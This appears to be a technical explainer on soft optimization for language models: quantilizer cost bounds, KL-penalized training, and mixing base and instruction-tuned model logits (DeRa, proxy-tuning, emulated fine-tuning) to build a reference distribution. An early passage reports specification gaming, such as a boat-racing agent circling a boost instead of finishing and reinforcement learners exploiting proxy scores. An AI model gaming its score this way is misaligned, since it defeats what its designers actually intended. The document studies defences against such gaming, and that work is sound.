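# Mixing the logits of pretrained and instruction-tuned language models to build a reference distribution for soft optimization

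## Trusted distributions, cost bounds and next-token probabilities

Soft optimization improves on a trusted source of behaviour by a limited amount instead of maximizing a score outright. The trusted source is called the reference distribution, and for a language model it is a probability distribution over the responses the model might write to a prompt. One way to build it is to mix the logits of two versions of the same model. Logits are the raw scores that determine next-token probabilities. The base model is trained only to predict text. The instruction-tuned model is the base model after further training to follow instructions and, usually, to decline harmful ones. An adjustable weight λ sets how much each model contributes to the mix.

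Soft optimization limits how hard a system pursues its score because scores leave out things that matter. A learning program in a boat-racing game drove in a small circle to hit the same boost again and again, and never finished the race. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists this among several cases where a system earned a high score in a way its designers did not want. A soft optimizer finds fewer such loopholes than a stronger one because it rarely does anything that the reference distribution would almost never do. How much protection this gives depends on the probabilities involved.

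### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, or in the words of *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), "raw, unnormalized predictions". They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: exponentiate each logit, then divide by the total. Writing b for the base model, $\ell_v$ for its logit on token v, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position t,

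$$b(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v)}{z_t}, \qquad z_t = \sum_{u} \exp(\ell_u).$$

The sum $z_t$ is the normalizer for that step. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the normalizer is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus $\log z_t$, which is constant for that step, so people who combine models use "adding logits" and "adding log-probabilities" interchangeably.

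To write a response the model samples a token, appends it, computes new logits and samples again. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole response y, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, is the product of the steps:

$$b(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The last factor is the probability of a special end-of-string token. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) points out that without this token, the products do not define a valid distribution over strings. Even with it, a model could in principle put some probability on never stopping. A model is called tight if the probabilities of its finite strings sum to 1, and the bounds below assume that the model is tight.

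Multiplying token probabilities makes the probability of a whole response extremely small. A 200-token response whose every token had probability 0.5 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is why programs store logarithms. Multiplication also compounds small differences between models. If another model gave each of those tokens 5% more probability (0.525 instead of 0.5), the whole response would be about 17,000 times as likely under that model. This factor is the density ratio between the two distributions at that response, and a soft optimizer has to limit it.

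### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents it as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. A quantilizer needs a reference distribution p, a score r(y) for each response, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks all responses from highest score to lowest, breaking ties in any order, and keeps the top responses that together hold a share q of the reference's probability. It then samples from these in proportion to p. With q = 0.01, it draws from the reference's best 1%. With q = 1, it is the reference itself, and as q shrinks towards 0, it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring response to which p gives any probability.

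Write Q(y) for the quantilizer's probability of response y. The central fact is that

$$Q(y) \le \frac{p(y)}{q} \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The proof has three cases, depending on the response's position in the ranking. If a response is above the cutoff, the quantilizer keeps it and scales up its probability, so Q(y) = p(y)/q. If it is below the cutoff, Q(y) = 0. The one response that straddles the cutoff receives the remaining probability. Together, this response and those above it hold at least q of the reference's probability, so scaling all of them up by 1/q would give a total of at least 1. The straddling response's share therefore cannot exceed p(y)/q.

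Now let c(y) be the cost of a response, a non-negative measure of its harm, which the score may miss entirely. Multiply both sides of the inequality by c(y) and add up over all responses:

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y)\,c(y).$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's. Using this bound requires knowing that costs are never negative and that their average under the reference is small, but not which responses are costly.

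If the expected cost under the reference is 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. If cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the reference produces harm once in 10,000 responses and the quantilizer at most once in 100. The quantilizer reaches that rate only if every harmful response lies in the top 1% by score, which would happen if the scorer mistook harmful responses for excellent ones.

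No method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If a method gave some response more than 1/q times its reference probability, and all the cost fell on that response, the method's expected cost would exceed 1/q times the reference's. A guarantee that covers every possible cost function therefore caps the probability of each response y at p(y)/q, where p(y) is its reference probability. The quantilizer maximizes expected score under this cap by giving each response as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total reaches 1.

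The cost bound depends heavily on cost never being negative. Carey split true performance into the score and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only subtract, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, where k is the expected hidden loss under the reference. If the hidden part is unbounded in both directions, no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee, and only sampling directly from the reference does. A reference may look harmless on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and selecting the top fraction can keep the harms while losing the benefits.

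Carey also ran quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, each with a score that differed from true performance. For example, the score in Mountain Car was how far right the car had moved, while the real aim was to finish quickly. Reinforcement learners trained on the score exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations at Hopper, a task about a one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, and not strictly even there, because the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations and could only approximate the distribution Q. Any practical version of the idea has some gap between the distribution in the proof and the one a program samples from.

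Nobody can rank all of a language model's possible responses, so the usual substitute is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1/q, best-of-N roughly imitates a q-quantilizer, and it has a similar bound with an even shorter proof. It can return y only if y is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N · p(y), so its expected cost is at most N times the reference's.

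Both bounds apply to one complete response. Quantilizing three responses separately with q = 0.01 can make each up to 100 times as probable as under the reference distribution, and a particular set of three up to a million times as probable. Expected costs that arise from the combination can grow by the same factor. MIRI lists repeated games as a case where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Quantilizing each token separately would be far worse, since with q = 0.5 the limit for a 200-token response is a factor of 2²⁰⁰.

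### KL-penalized optimization

The more common form of soft optimization in language-model training uses a penalty in place of a cutoff. The KL divergence from a distribution π to the reference p is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours responses that p makes rare. KL-penalized optimization looks for the π that maximizes

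$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p),$$

where β sets the price of departing from the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

This follows from the definition of KL(π‖π*), which expands to KL(π‖p) minus the expected score divided by β, plus log Z. The objective above therefore equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*.

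The optimum reweights each response in the reference by the exponential of its score divided by β. If β = 0.5 and two responses are equally likely under the reference but differ by 1 in score, the higher-scoring one becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. A large β leaves the reference nearly unchanged. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

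Density ratios are also capped here if scores lie between 0 and 1. Z is then at least 1, so no response becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference. Setting β to about 0.217 makes that factor 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. This cap no longer holds if scores have no upper limit. Because the KL divergence is an average, it can then stay small while a few very rare responses become enormously more likely.

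Z is a sum over every possible response, unlike the one-step normalizer $z_t$, which is a sum over one vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses 200 tokens long, Z has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, so nobody computes it. Developers instead train a model towards π* or sample in a way that approximates it.

### Low cost and good coverage

Quantilizers and KL penalties only reweight the outputs a reference distribution already contains, so harmful outputs can carry over. If the reference has an expected cost of 0.02, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 0.02/0.01 = 2. This bound is uninformative if costs cannot exceed 1.

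The other requirement is coverage, meaning how much probability the reference gives to the good responses that an optimizer needs to find. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure it by a number that falls as coverage improves. For each prompt, they take 1 divided by the probability of an optimal response, which is the expected number of draws needed to get one, and average this over prompts. If the average is C, best-of-N fails to return an optimal response with probability at most C/N. If C = 50, 1,000 draws are therefore enough to keep the failure rate at or below 5%.

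In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a finer measure, which is the chance that a response drawn from a target distribution is at least N times rarer under the model than under the target. They prove that keeping this chance small is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. The KL divergence from the target to the model is the mean of the log-ratio whose tail they measure, so it can miss the rare responses that determine whether a search succeeds.

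Training cannot reweight responses that the base model never produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Qwen3-8B Base, an openly available base model, a particular quotation by rewarding the model whenever it produced the quotation. The quotation never appeared in 10,000 samples before training, and the training failed completely. Coverage can also disappear during training. Huang and colleagues construct a case where the base model needs at most six draws on average to find the optimal response, yet gradient training makes that response exponentially unlikely for a long time, even with a KL penalty and a rising average score. The formula for π* describes the optimum, but training may take a very long time to reach it. Huang and colleagues restore progress by repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest version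 of the model. This seems like a poor trade-off for a soft optimizer, since each reset weakens the constraint to stay close to the distribution that people had reason to trust.

For a quantilizer that has to solve the task, the important quantity is the reference's expected cost divided by the probability it gives to solutions. For example, a broad reference might have an expected cost of 0.0001 and give probability 0.01 to responses that solve the task. If the score ranks those responses at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns a solution every time, with expected cost at most 0.01. A narrow reference might have a tenth of the expected cost, 0.00001, but give solutions a probability of only 0.0001. The quantilizer then needs q = 0.0001 to return a solution every time, and the bound rises to 0.1, ten times higher than with the broad reference.

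A reference with a low value of that ratio could come from human behavior. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, proposes doing this with a language model by training it on human writing, then prompting it to continue as a good person describing how to accomplish the task. The post acknowledges that the model might instead continue as someone who only believes they are good, and that smaller values of q lead to less likely and less trustworthy text.

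Neither base models nor instruction-tuned models clearly offer both safety and coverage. Base models, as Korbak and colleagues note, tend to reproduce the offensiveness, bias and dishonesty of their training data. Instruction-tuned models are usually safer, but *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that they often lose coverage. With 128 attempts per task on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma-4 31B solved over 85% of tasks, while the tuned version solved 56%. The base version had the help of a simple prompt and a lenient tool interface.

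A mixture gives weight λ to the instruction-tuned model's logits and 1 − λ to the base model's, so λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 is the tuned one. Does changing λ trade coverage against harm in a principled way? Does the resulting distribution give whole responses well-defined probabilities that we can use in a 1/q bound?

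## How the logits of two or three models are combined

A program can mix two language models while it generates text, with no further training. It only needs both models' logits at every step. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, give the procedure as a loop:

1. Run the base model b and the instruction-tuned model a on the prompt and the response so far. This gives two lists of logits, $\ell^b$ and $\ell^a$.
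2. Multiply a's logits by λ and b's by 1 − λ, then add the two results for each token.
3. Apply softmax to the sums, then sample and append a token as with a single model. Return to step 1 unless that token ends the response.

The probability of token v at each step is therefore

$$p_\lambda(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\,\ell^a + (1-\lambda)\,\ell^b\big)_v \;\propto\; b(v)^{1-\lambda}\,a(v)^{\lambda},$$

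where b(v) and a(v) are the two models' probabilities for v at that step. The second form holds because exponentiating a sum gives a product, and the two models' own normalizers cancel. The mixture is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions.

Suppose the prompt asks how to pick a lock, and the vocabulary has four tokens. "First" begins a set of instructions. "You" could begin instructions or a suggestion to call a locksmith. "Same" begins a forum reply like "Same problem here", and "Sorry" begins a refusal. The logits below are made up.

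| Token | b's logit | a's logit | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.474 | 0.210 | 0.007 |
| You | 1 | 1 | 0.206 | 0.287 | 0.210 | 0.018 |
| Same | 1 | −2 | 0.206 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.00004 |
| Sorry | −1 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.174 | 0.570 | 0.976 |

At λ = 0.5 the combined logits are 1.5, 1, −0.5 and 0.5. "You" then has a probability of 0.287, which is higher than under either model. Averaging the probabilities instead of the logits would give it 0.208. A geometric mean shifts probability from tokens that either model makes unlikely to tokens that are reasonably likely under both.

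At λ = 2 the combined logits are 2a − b, or 0, 1, −5 and 5. This extrapolates past a in the direction that tuning moved the logits. Each increase of 1 in λ multiplies the odds of "Sorry" over "First" by e⁴ ≈ 55, so a modest change in λ can nearly eliminate a token. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried values up to 10. In one example, about making a fake credit card, the output at λ = 10 had begun to run words together.

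### Five methods and their formulas

Several methods add and subtract logits in this way for different purposes, and some use models of two sizes. Below, B is a large base model, and b and a are the base and tuned versions of a smaller one.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2023 to improve open-ended text. It uses two base models, a large one B and a small one b. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes it as subtracting the small model's log-probabilities, scaled by a constant κ, from the large model's, which gives the combined logits $\ell^B - \kappa\,\ell^b$. This rewards tokens that become more likely as models get larger, but it can also reward nonsense. With κ = 1, a token with probability 10⁻⁶ under B and 10⁻⁹ under b scores 1,000, the ratio of the two, while a sensible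 token with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 scores 1.2. Contrastive decoding therefore also needs a mask to remove tokens that are implausible under the large model.

DExperts, short for decoding-time experts, dates from 2021. It steers a model towards or away from an attribute such as toxicity by adding the logits of an "expert" and subtracting those of an "anti-expert". With a as the expert and b as the anti-expert, the combined logits are

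$$\ell^B + \lambda\,(\ell^a - \ell^b).$$

Emulated fine-tuning uses the same sum with λ = 1. Mitchell and colleagues combined pretraining at one model size with tuning at another to separate the gains from each. They call the difference between the tuned and base log-probabilities the behaviour delta. Their "up-scaling" setup adds the delta from a pair of small models to the log-probabilities of a large base model.

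One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives high probability to places but does not favour the right one. The large base model, B, favours the right place but also gives high probability to the year of his birth. Suppose, for illustration, that B gives 0.60 to the year, 0.35 to Paris and 0.05 to another city. The small base model, b, gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the small tuned model, a, gives them 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The ratio a(v)/b(v) is then about 0.03 for the year and 2.45 for each city. Multiplying B's probabilities by these ratios gives about 0.02 for the year, 0.86 for Paris and 0.12 for the other city.

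The same method can blend two deltas. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then weighted the two deltas by w and 1 − w. If the base model is the same size as the tuned ones, its logits cancel out, leaving a weighted average of the two tuned models' logits. Adjusting w changes the balance between the two kinds of tuning in a reference distribution, whereas λ sets how much tuning to apply.

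Proxy-tuning uses the same formula to customize models that are too expensive to tune or whose weights are private. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat to steer the 13B and 70B base models. Their main experiments kept λ at 1, and a separate test varied it from 0.2 to 2.

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) is the two-model loop at the start of this section. Liu, Guo and colleagues built it to find a good strength for the training KL penalty without retraining a model for each candidate value. Changing λ approximates changing the penalty, as the next section shows. In their experiments, b is a supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from example responses but not from human preferences. They note that a pretrained model can be used instead. This choice affects the reference distribution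 because a supervised fine-tuned model has already lost some of the base model's range.

| Method | Models used | Weights on their logits | Adjustable scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Large base, small base | +1, −κ | Yes, κ |
| DExperts | Base, expert, anti-expert | +1, +λ, −λ | Yes |
| Emulated fine-tuning | Base of one size, tuned and base of another | +1, +1, −1 | Not in the basic form; can reweight several deltas |
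| Proxy-tuning | Large base, small tuned, small base | +1, +1, −1 | Optional λ |
| DeRa | Tuned, base | λ, 1 − λ | Yes, including above 1 |

The three-model sum reduces to the two-model mixture when B and b are the same model, because $\ell^b + \lambda(\ell^a - \ell^b)$ equals $\lambda\,\ell^a + (1-\lambda)\,\ell^b$.

### Why a borrowed delta is an approximation

Unlike the two-model mixture, which is exactly the tuned model at λ = 1, the three-model sum has no exact endpoint. Call the tuned version of the large model A, whether or not anyone has trained it. The sum at full weight is $\ell^B + \ell^a - \ell^b$, and it falls short of A's logits by

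$$(\ell^A - \ell^B) - (\ell^a - \ell^b).$$

This is the large model's delta minus the small pair's delta. The sum reproduces A only if tuning shifts each token's logit by the same amount at both sizes, apart from a constant that softmax ignores. There is little reason to expect that, since tuning can teach a large model things that a small one cannot learn.

Liu, Han and colleagues could measure the gap because tuned versions of the large Llama 2 models exist. Averaged over five evaluations, proxy-tuning covered 91% of the distance between the 13B base model and its tuned version, and 88% at 70B. It fell much further short in arithmetic. On GSM, a set of word problems, the 70B base model scored 9.6%, the proxy-tuned one 32.0% and the directly tuned one 51.8%. Proxy-tuning did even worse on code, where adding a larger base model slightly reduced the small tuned model's performance. On one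 set of Python problems, the small code model alone had a 69% chance of solving a problem within ten tries, compared with 66% for the proxy-tuned 13B model and 79% for a 13B model tuned on code.

The delta also depends on how each model is prompted. In the instruction-tuning experiments, the tuned model received the prompt wrapped in chat markers and, for one benchmark, a system message asking for safe and honest answers. The two base models received a plain prompt, so the delta included the effect of the chat format as well as the effect of tuning. The prompt formats have to be fixed along with λ, because changing either changes the reference distribution.

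For soft optimization, the two-model mixture has the advantage that people can test the model at each endpoint separately. The three-model sum at full weight is a new distribution, so evidence that the small tuned model is safe does not necessarily apply to it. The three-model sum is most useful when nobody has tuned the large model or is able to.

### Vocabularies and access to logits

Adding logits only makes sense if each position refers to the same token in every model's vocabulary. A base model and its tuned version usually share a vocabulary, so the two-model mixture rarely has a mismatch. The three-model sum can combine different model families, but only if their vocabularies match.

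*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by mixing the models' predictions over bytes, the small units that encode all digital text. Its method, ByteSampler, converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. It considers every valid way to split the text into tokens, including splits in which the last token runs past the end of the text, then groups these by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. These last splits are needed because the text may stop partway through a token. OLMo2-1B, for example, gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", because " world" is always a single token in its training data. After the conversion, every model has a distribution over the same set of bytes, so their logits can be added as usual.

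The conversion preserves each model's distribution over text, except for any probability on token sequences that the model's tokenizer would never produce. It works for tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding, the most common type. Hayase and colleagues used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and base versions of OLMo2-1B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the combination scored 76.6%, compared with 55.3% for Llama alone and 51.9% for the small tuned model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, the combination only tied with the small tuned model at 33.5%.

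Byte-level generation is slower because a token usually covers several bytes. Softmax renormalizes the mixture after every byte instead of after every token, so for λ strictly between 0 and 1, byte-level mixing generally produces a different distribution over responses from token-level mixing, even if both models have the same vocabulary. The definition of the reference distribution must therefore include the unit of mixing.

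Mixing also requires the full list of logits, which commercial services may not provide. When Liu, Han and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to GPT-3.5, the service returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens and did not let them continue a partly written response. They therefore tested only multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. Steering with a small model trained on recent news raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, but the setup could not have been used to sample a full response from the mixture.

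### The cost of extra models

Running two models of the same size doubles the time and memory of decoding. The three-model sum needs one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small models at each step, so its relative overhead shrinks as the large model grows. Liu, Han and colleagues measured slowdowns of about 2.4 times at 13B and 1.5 times at 70B compared with a directly tuned model. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them in parallel was about as fast as the tuned model, but used three GPUs instead of one.

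In instruction-tuning experiments, proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at only 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the dataset, and most often near the start of the response. Steering only the first few tokens to save time worked poorly, because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly once the steering stopped.

Speculative decoding saves time while preserving the steering. Mitchell and colleagues had the small tuned model draft a block of several tokens by itself. The large and small base models then processed the whole block in one pass each, since transformers can compute the logits for many positions at once when the text is already written. The program computed the three-model distribution at every position, sampled from it and compared the samples with the draft. It kept the tokens up to the first disagreement, then restarted from there.

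Because the program still samples every token from the three-model distribution, the output is the same as with ordinary decoding. Drafting blocks of eight tokens raised the speed from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second on a dataset of everyday requests and from 6.1 to 15.1 on a dataset of factual questions. Blocks of 16 were slower than blocks of eight, presumably because the program had to discard more of each draft.

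The same approach could speed up a two-model mixture, though by less. If model a drafts k tokens and model b checks them in one pass, the time for a block falls from about 2k passes to k + 1, so the speedup is less than a factor of two. The speedup would also shrink as λ moves away from 1, because the mixture would disagree with a's drafts more often.

### Rare tokens

Subtracting logits means dividing by probabilities, and models estimate very small probabilities badly. In emulated fine-tuning, the final probability of a token is proportional to a(v) · B(v)/b(v). Suppose a token has probability a(v) = 10⁻⁵ under the small tuned model, b(v) = 10⁻⁸ under the small base model and B(v) = 10⁻⁴ under the large base model. Its score is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁸ = 0.1. If the scores of the other tokens add up to about 1, this token gets a final probability of about 9%, which is about 900 times the highest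 probability that any of the three models gives it. Sampling one bad token like this can derail the rest of a response.

Mitchell and colleagues tried a fix that ignores the ratio B(v)/b(v) for unlikely tokens. They took the smallest set of tokens whose total probability under the small tuned model exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, reweighted the tokens in it as usual, and set the ratio to 1 for all others. Tokens outside the set therefore keep their probability under the small tuned model, up to renormalization, whereas ordinary top-p sampling gives them a probability of zero.

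Truncation had a small measured benefit. Without it, the up-scaled Llama 2 model made 0.300 factual errors per prompt, as judged by GPT-4. A threshold of 0.95 reduced this to 0.289, but thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8 increased it to about 0.35. Helpfulness scores stayed between 66.8 and 67.2 throughout. The average error rate is a weak test of truncation because the failures it is meant to fix are rare, and they could be serious without changing the average much.

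The two-model mixture avoids the problem as long as λ is between 0 and 1. In that range $b(v)^{1-\lambda}a(v)^{\lambda}$ never exceeds the larger of the two probabilities, so only renormalization can raise a token's probability above both. In the lock-picking example at λ = 0.5, renormalization multiplied every token's score by 1.38, which raised "You" above its probability in both models.

Extrapolation can again give rare tokens too much probability. At λ = 2 the score is a(v)²/b(v), so a token with probability 10⁻⁴ under a and 10⁻⁹ under b gets a score of 10. If the models agree on all other tokens, those scores add up to about 1, and the rare token gets about 91% of the probability. Truncation would work here too, by using a(v) unchanged outside the set of likely tokens. For a reference distribution, this is a reason to prefer λ between 0 and 1 unless tests show that higher values don't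 give rare tokens too much probability.

### Replacing the mixture with one model

Distillation trains one model to imitate the mixture. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, minimize the KL divergence from the model's next-token distribution to the mixture's, added up over the tokens of a response:

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\lambda(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

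where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The result runs at the cost of a single model, but each value of λ needs its own training run. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest a related shortcut, which is to use the mixture to find a promising λ and then train a model from scratch with the corresponding penalty.

Zhu and colleagues also built a model in which λ stays adjustable. They insert an extra layer before the original first layer, initialized to pass its input through unchanged, and train only this layer on human preferences. During generation, they run the text through the network both with and without the trained layer and mix the two sets of logits with weights λ and 1 − λ. Because the two paths share nearly all their weights, this avoids most of the memory needed for a second model. Most of the extra computation remains, because both paths run through all the later layers.

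On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B had win rates of 3.6% at λ = 0, 14.0% at 0.5, 24.4% at 1 and 34.3% at 2, compared with 26.2% for training the whole model on preferences. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, scores for the second turn of a conversation rose from 7.01 at λ = 0 to 7.53 at 0.5, then fell to 5.58 at 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to preference data that contained only single-turn conversations. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so these results cover only one response per prompt and provide no direct evidence about the range of responses a soft optimizer would sample from.

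Weight averaging is the substitute that takes the least compute. It multiplies the tuned model's parameters by λ and the base model's by 1 − λ, adds them and runs the result as one model. This is not equivalent to mixing logits, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, suppose a network only multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If both weights are 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned one, an input of 1 gives outputs of 1 and 9, which average 5. The averaged weights are both 2, so the averaged model outputs 4. On Zephyr-7b, a chat model, Liu, Guo and colleagues found that averaging weights was workable but performed worse than mixing logits on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. There is also no formula connecting the averaged model's probabilities to a(v) and b(v), so a bound on the harm of its responses would have to come from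 testing the averaged model itself.

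## What the mixing weight means: penalty strength and a pair of reference models

The weight λ has an exact meaning for the whole-response mixture, which combines the two models' probabilities for complete responses and normalizes once:

$$P_\lambda(y) = \frac{b(y)^{1-\lambda}\,a(y)^{\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_y b(y)^{1-\lambda}\,a(y)^{\lambda}.$$

The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas omit it. Unlike $P_\lambda$, the sampling loop normalizes at every token, so it generally produces a different distribution, as the next section explains. In $P_\lambda$, λ sets the strength of a KL penalty if the model $a$ was trained in a particular way. λ also divides a penalty between two reference models, however $a$ was trained.

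### λ as the strength of a penalty

Suppose a is the exact optimum of KL-penalized training with reference b, score r and penalty strength β. Then a(y) = b(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{r(y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{a(y)}{b(y)} + \log Z.$$

Anyone who has both models can therefore recover the score of every response, up to a constant. Liu, Guo and colleagues used this to work out what the same training would have produced at strength β/λ. That optimum is proportional to b(y) exp(λr(y)/β), and substituting the expression above gives

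$$b(y)\left[\frac{a(y)}{b(y)}\,Z\right]^{\lambda} \;\propto\; b(y)^{1-\lambda}\,a(y)^{\lambda}.$$

The factor $Z^\lambda$ is the same for every response, so normalization removes it. The whole-response mixture at λ is the optimum at strength β/λ.

If β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 corresponds to a penalty strength of 0.2 and λ = 2 to a strength of 0.05. At λ = 0 the penalty is infinite and the optimum is b. If two responses are equally likely under b but their scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring one is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other under a, 2.7 times as likely at λ = 0.5, and 55 times as likely at λ = 2. A negative λ reverses the sign of the score, so the mixture favours responses that training discouraged.

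The result extends to several tuned models. If training from the same b at the same β produced $a_1$ for score $r_1$ and $a_2$ for score $r_2$, then the normalized product $b^{1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2}\,a_1^{\lambda_1}a_2^{\lambda_2}$ is the optimum for the combined score $\lambda_1 r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2$.

### λ as a division between two references

Now suppose a developer penalizes an optimizer π for departing from either model, with weight 1 − λ on the base model and λ on the tuned one. Because the weights add to 1, the two penalties combine:

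$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|b) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|a) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{b(y)^{1-\lambda}a(y)^{\lambda}} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|P_\lambda) - \log Z_\lambda.$$

Only the KL term on the right depends on π, and it is zero when π = $P_\lambda$, so the mixture minimizes the weighted penalty. *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020) gives the same property for the geometric path, which is what statisticians call this family of distributions.

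If the developer also has a score to maximize and multiplies the combined penalty by β, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; b(y)^{1-\lambda}\,a(y)^{\lambda}\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

This is ordinary KL-penalized optimization with the mixture as its reference. Training does not require computing $Z_\lambda$, because $\log Z_\lambda$ is the same for every π. The developer only needs the log-probabilities that π, b and a assign to each sampled response.

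Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) proved this for any number of references in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. An earlier method, multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO), maximized only a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a weighted harmonic mean of the references instead of a geometric one. With the exact solution, a response gets zero probability if any reference gives it zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so a language model used as a reference can make a response much less likely but can't rule it out. If a response has probability 10⁻² under b and 10⁻¹² under a, its geometric mean before normalization is 10⁻⁷ at λ = 0.5 but 10⁻³ at λ = 0.1. A small λ therefore removes much of the protection that a's near-zero probability provides.

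In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained models with a penalty that used two references, the starting model and the current version of the model in training. They compared this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that penalizes departures from the starting model and separately limits the size of each update. A language model judged the responses to 1,000 test prompts about helpfulness. PPO's responses beat the starting model's 80.9% of the time. The two-reference version without PPO's update limit beat the starting model 88.4% of the time and PPO 58.5% of the time.

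These gains came with a moving reference, which makes the method a weak restraint. Call the starting model b and the current version a, with weight λ on a. If every round of training reached its optimum, the process would settle where, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{a(y)}{b(y)} = \lambda\log\frac{a(y)}{b(y)} + \frac{r(y)}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{a(y)}{b(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{(1-\lambda)\beta}.$$

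The result is the ordinary optimum with reference b and strength (1 − λ)β. At λ = 0.9, the penalty strength is only a tenth of β. A soft optimizer that uses the mixture for safety needs to keep both references fixed.

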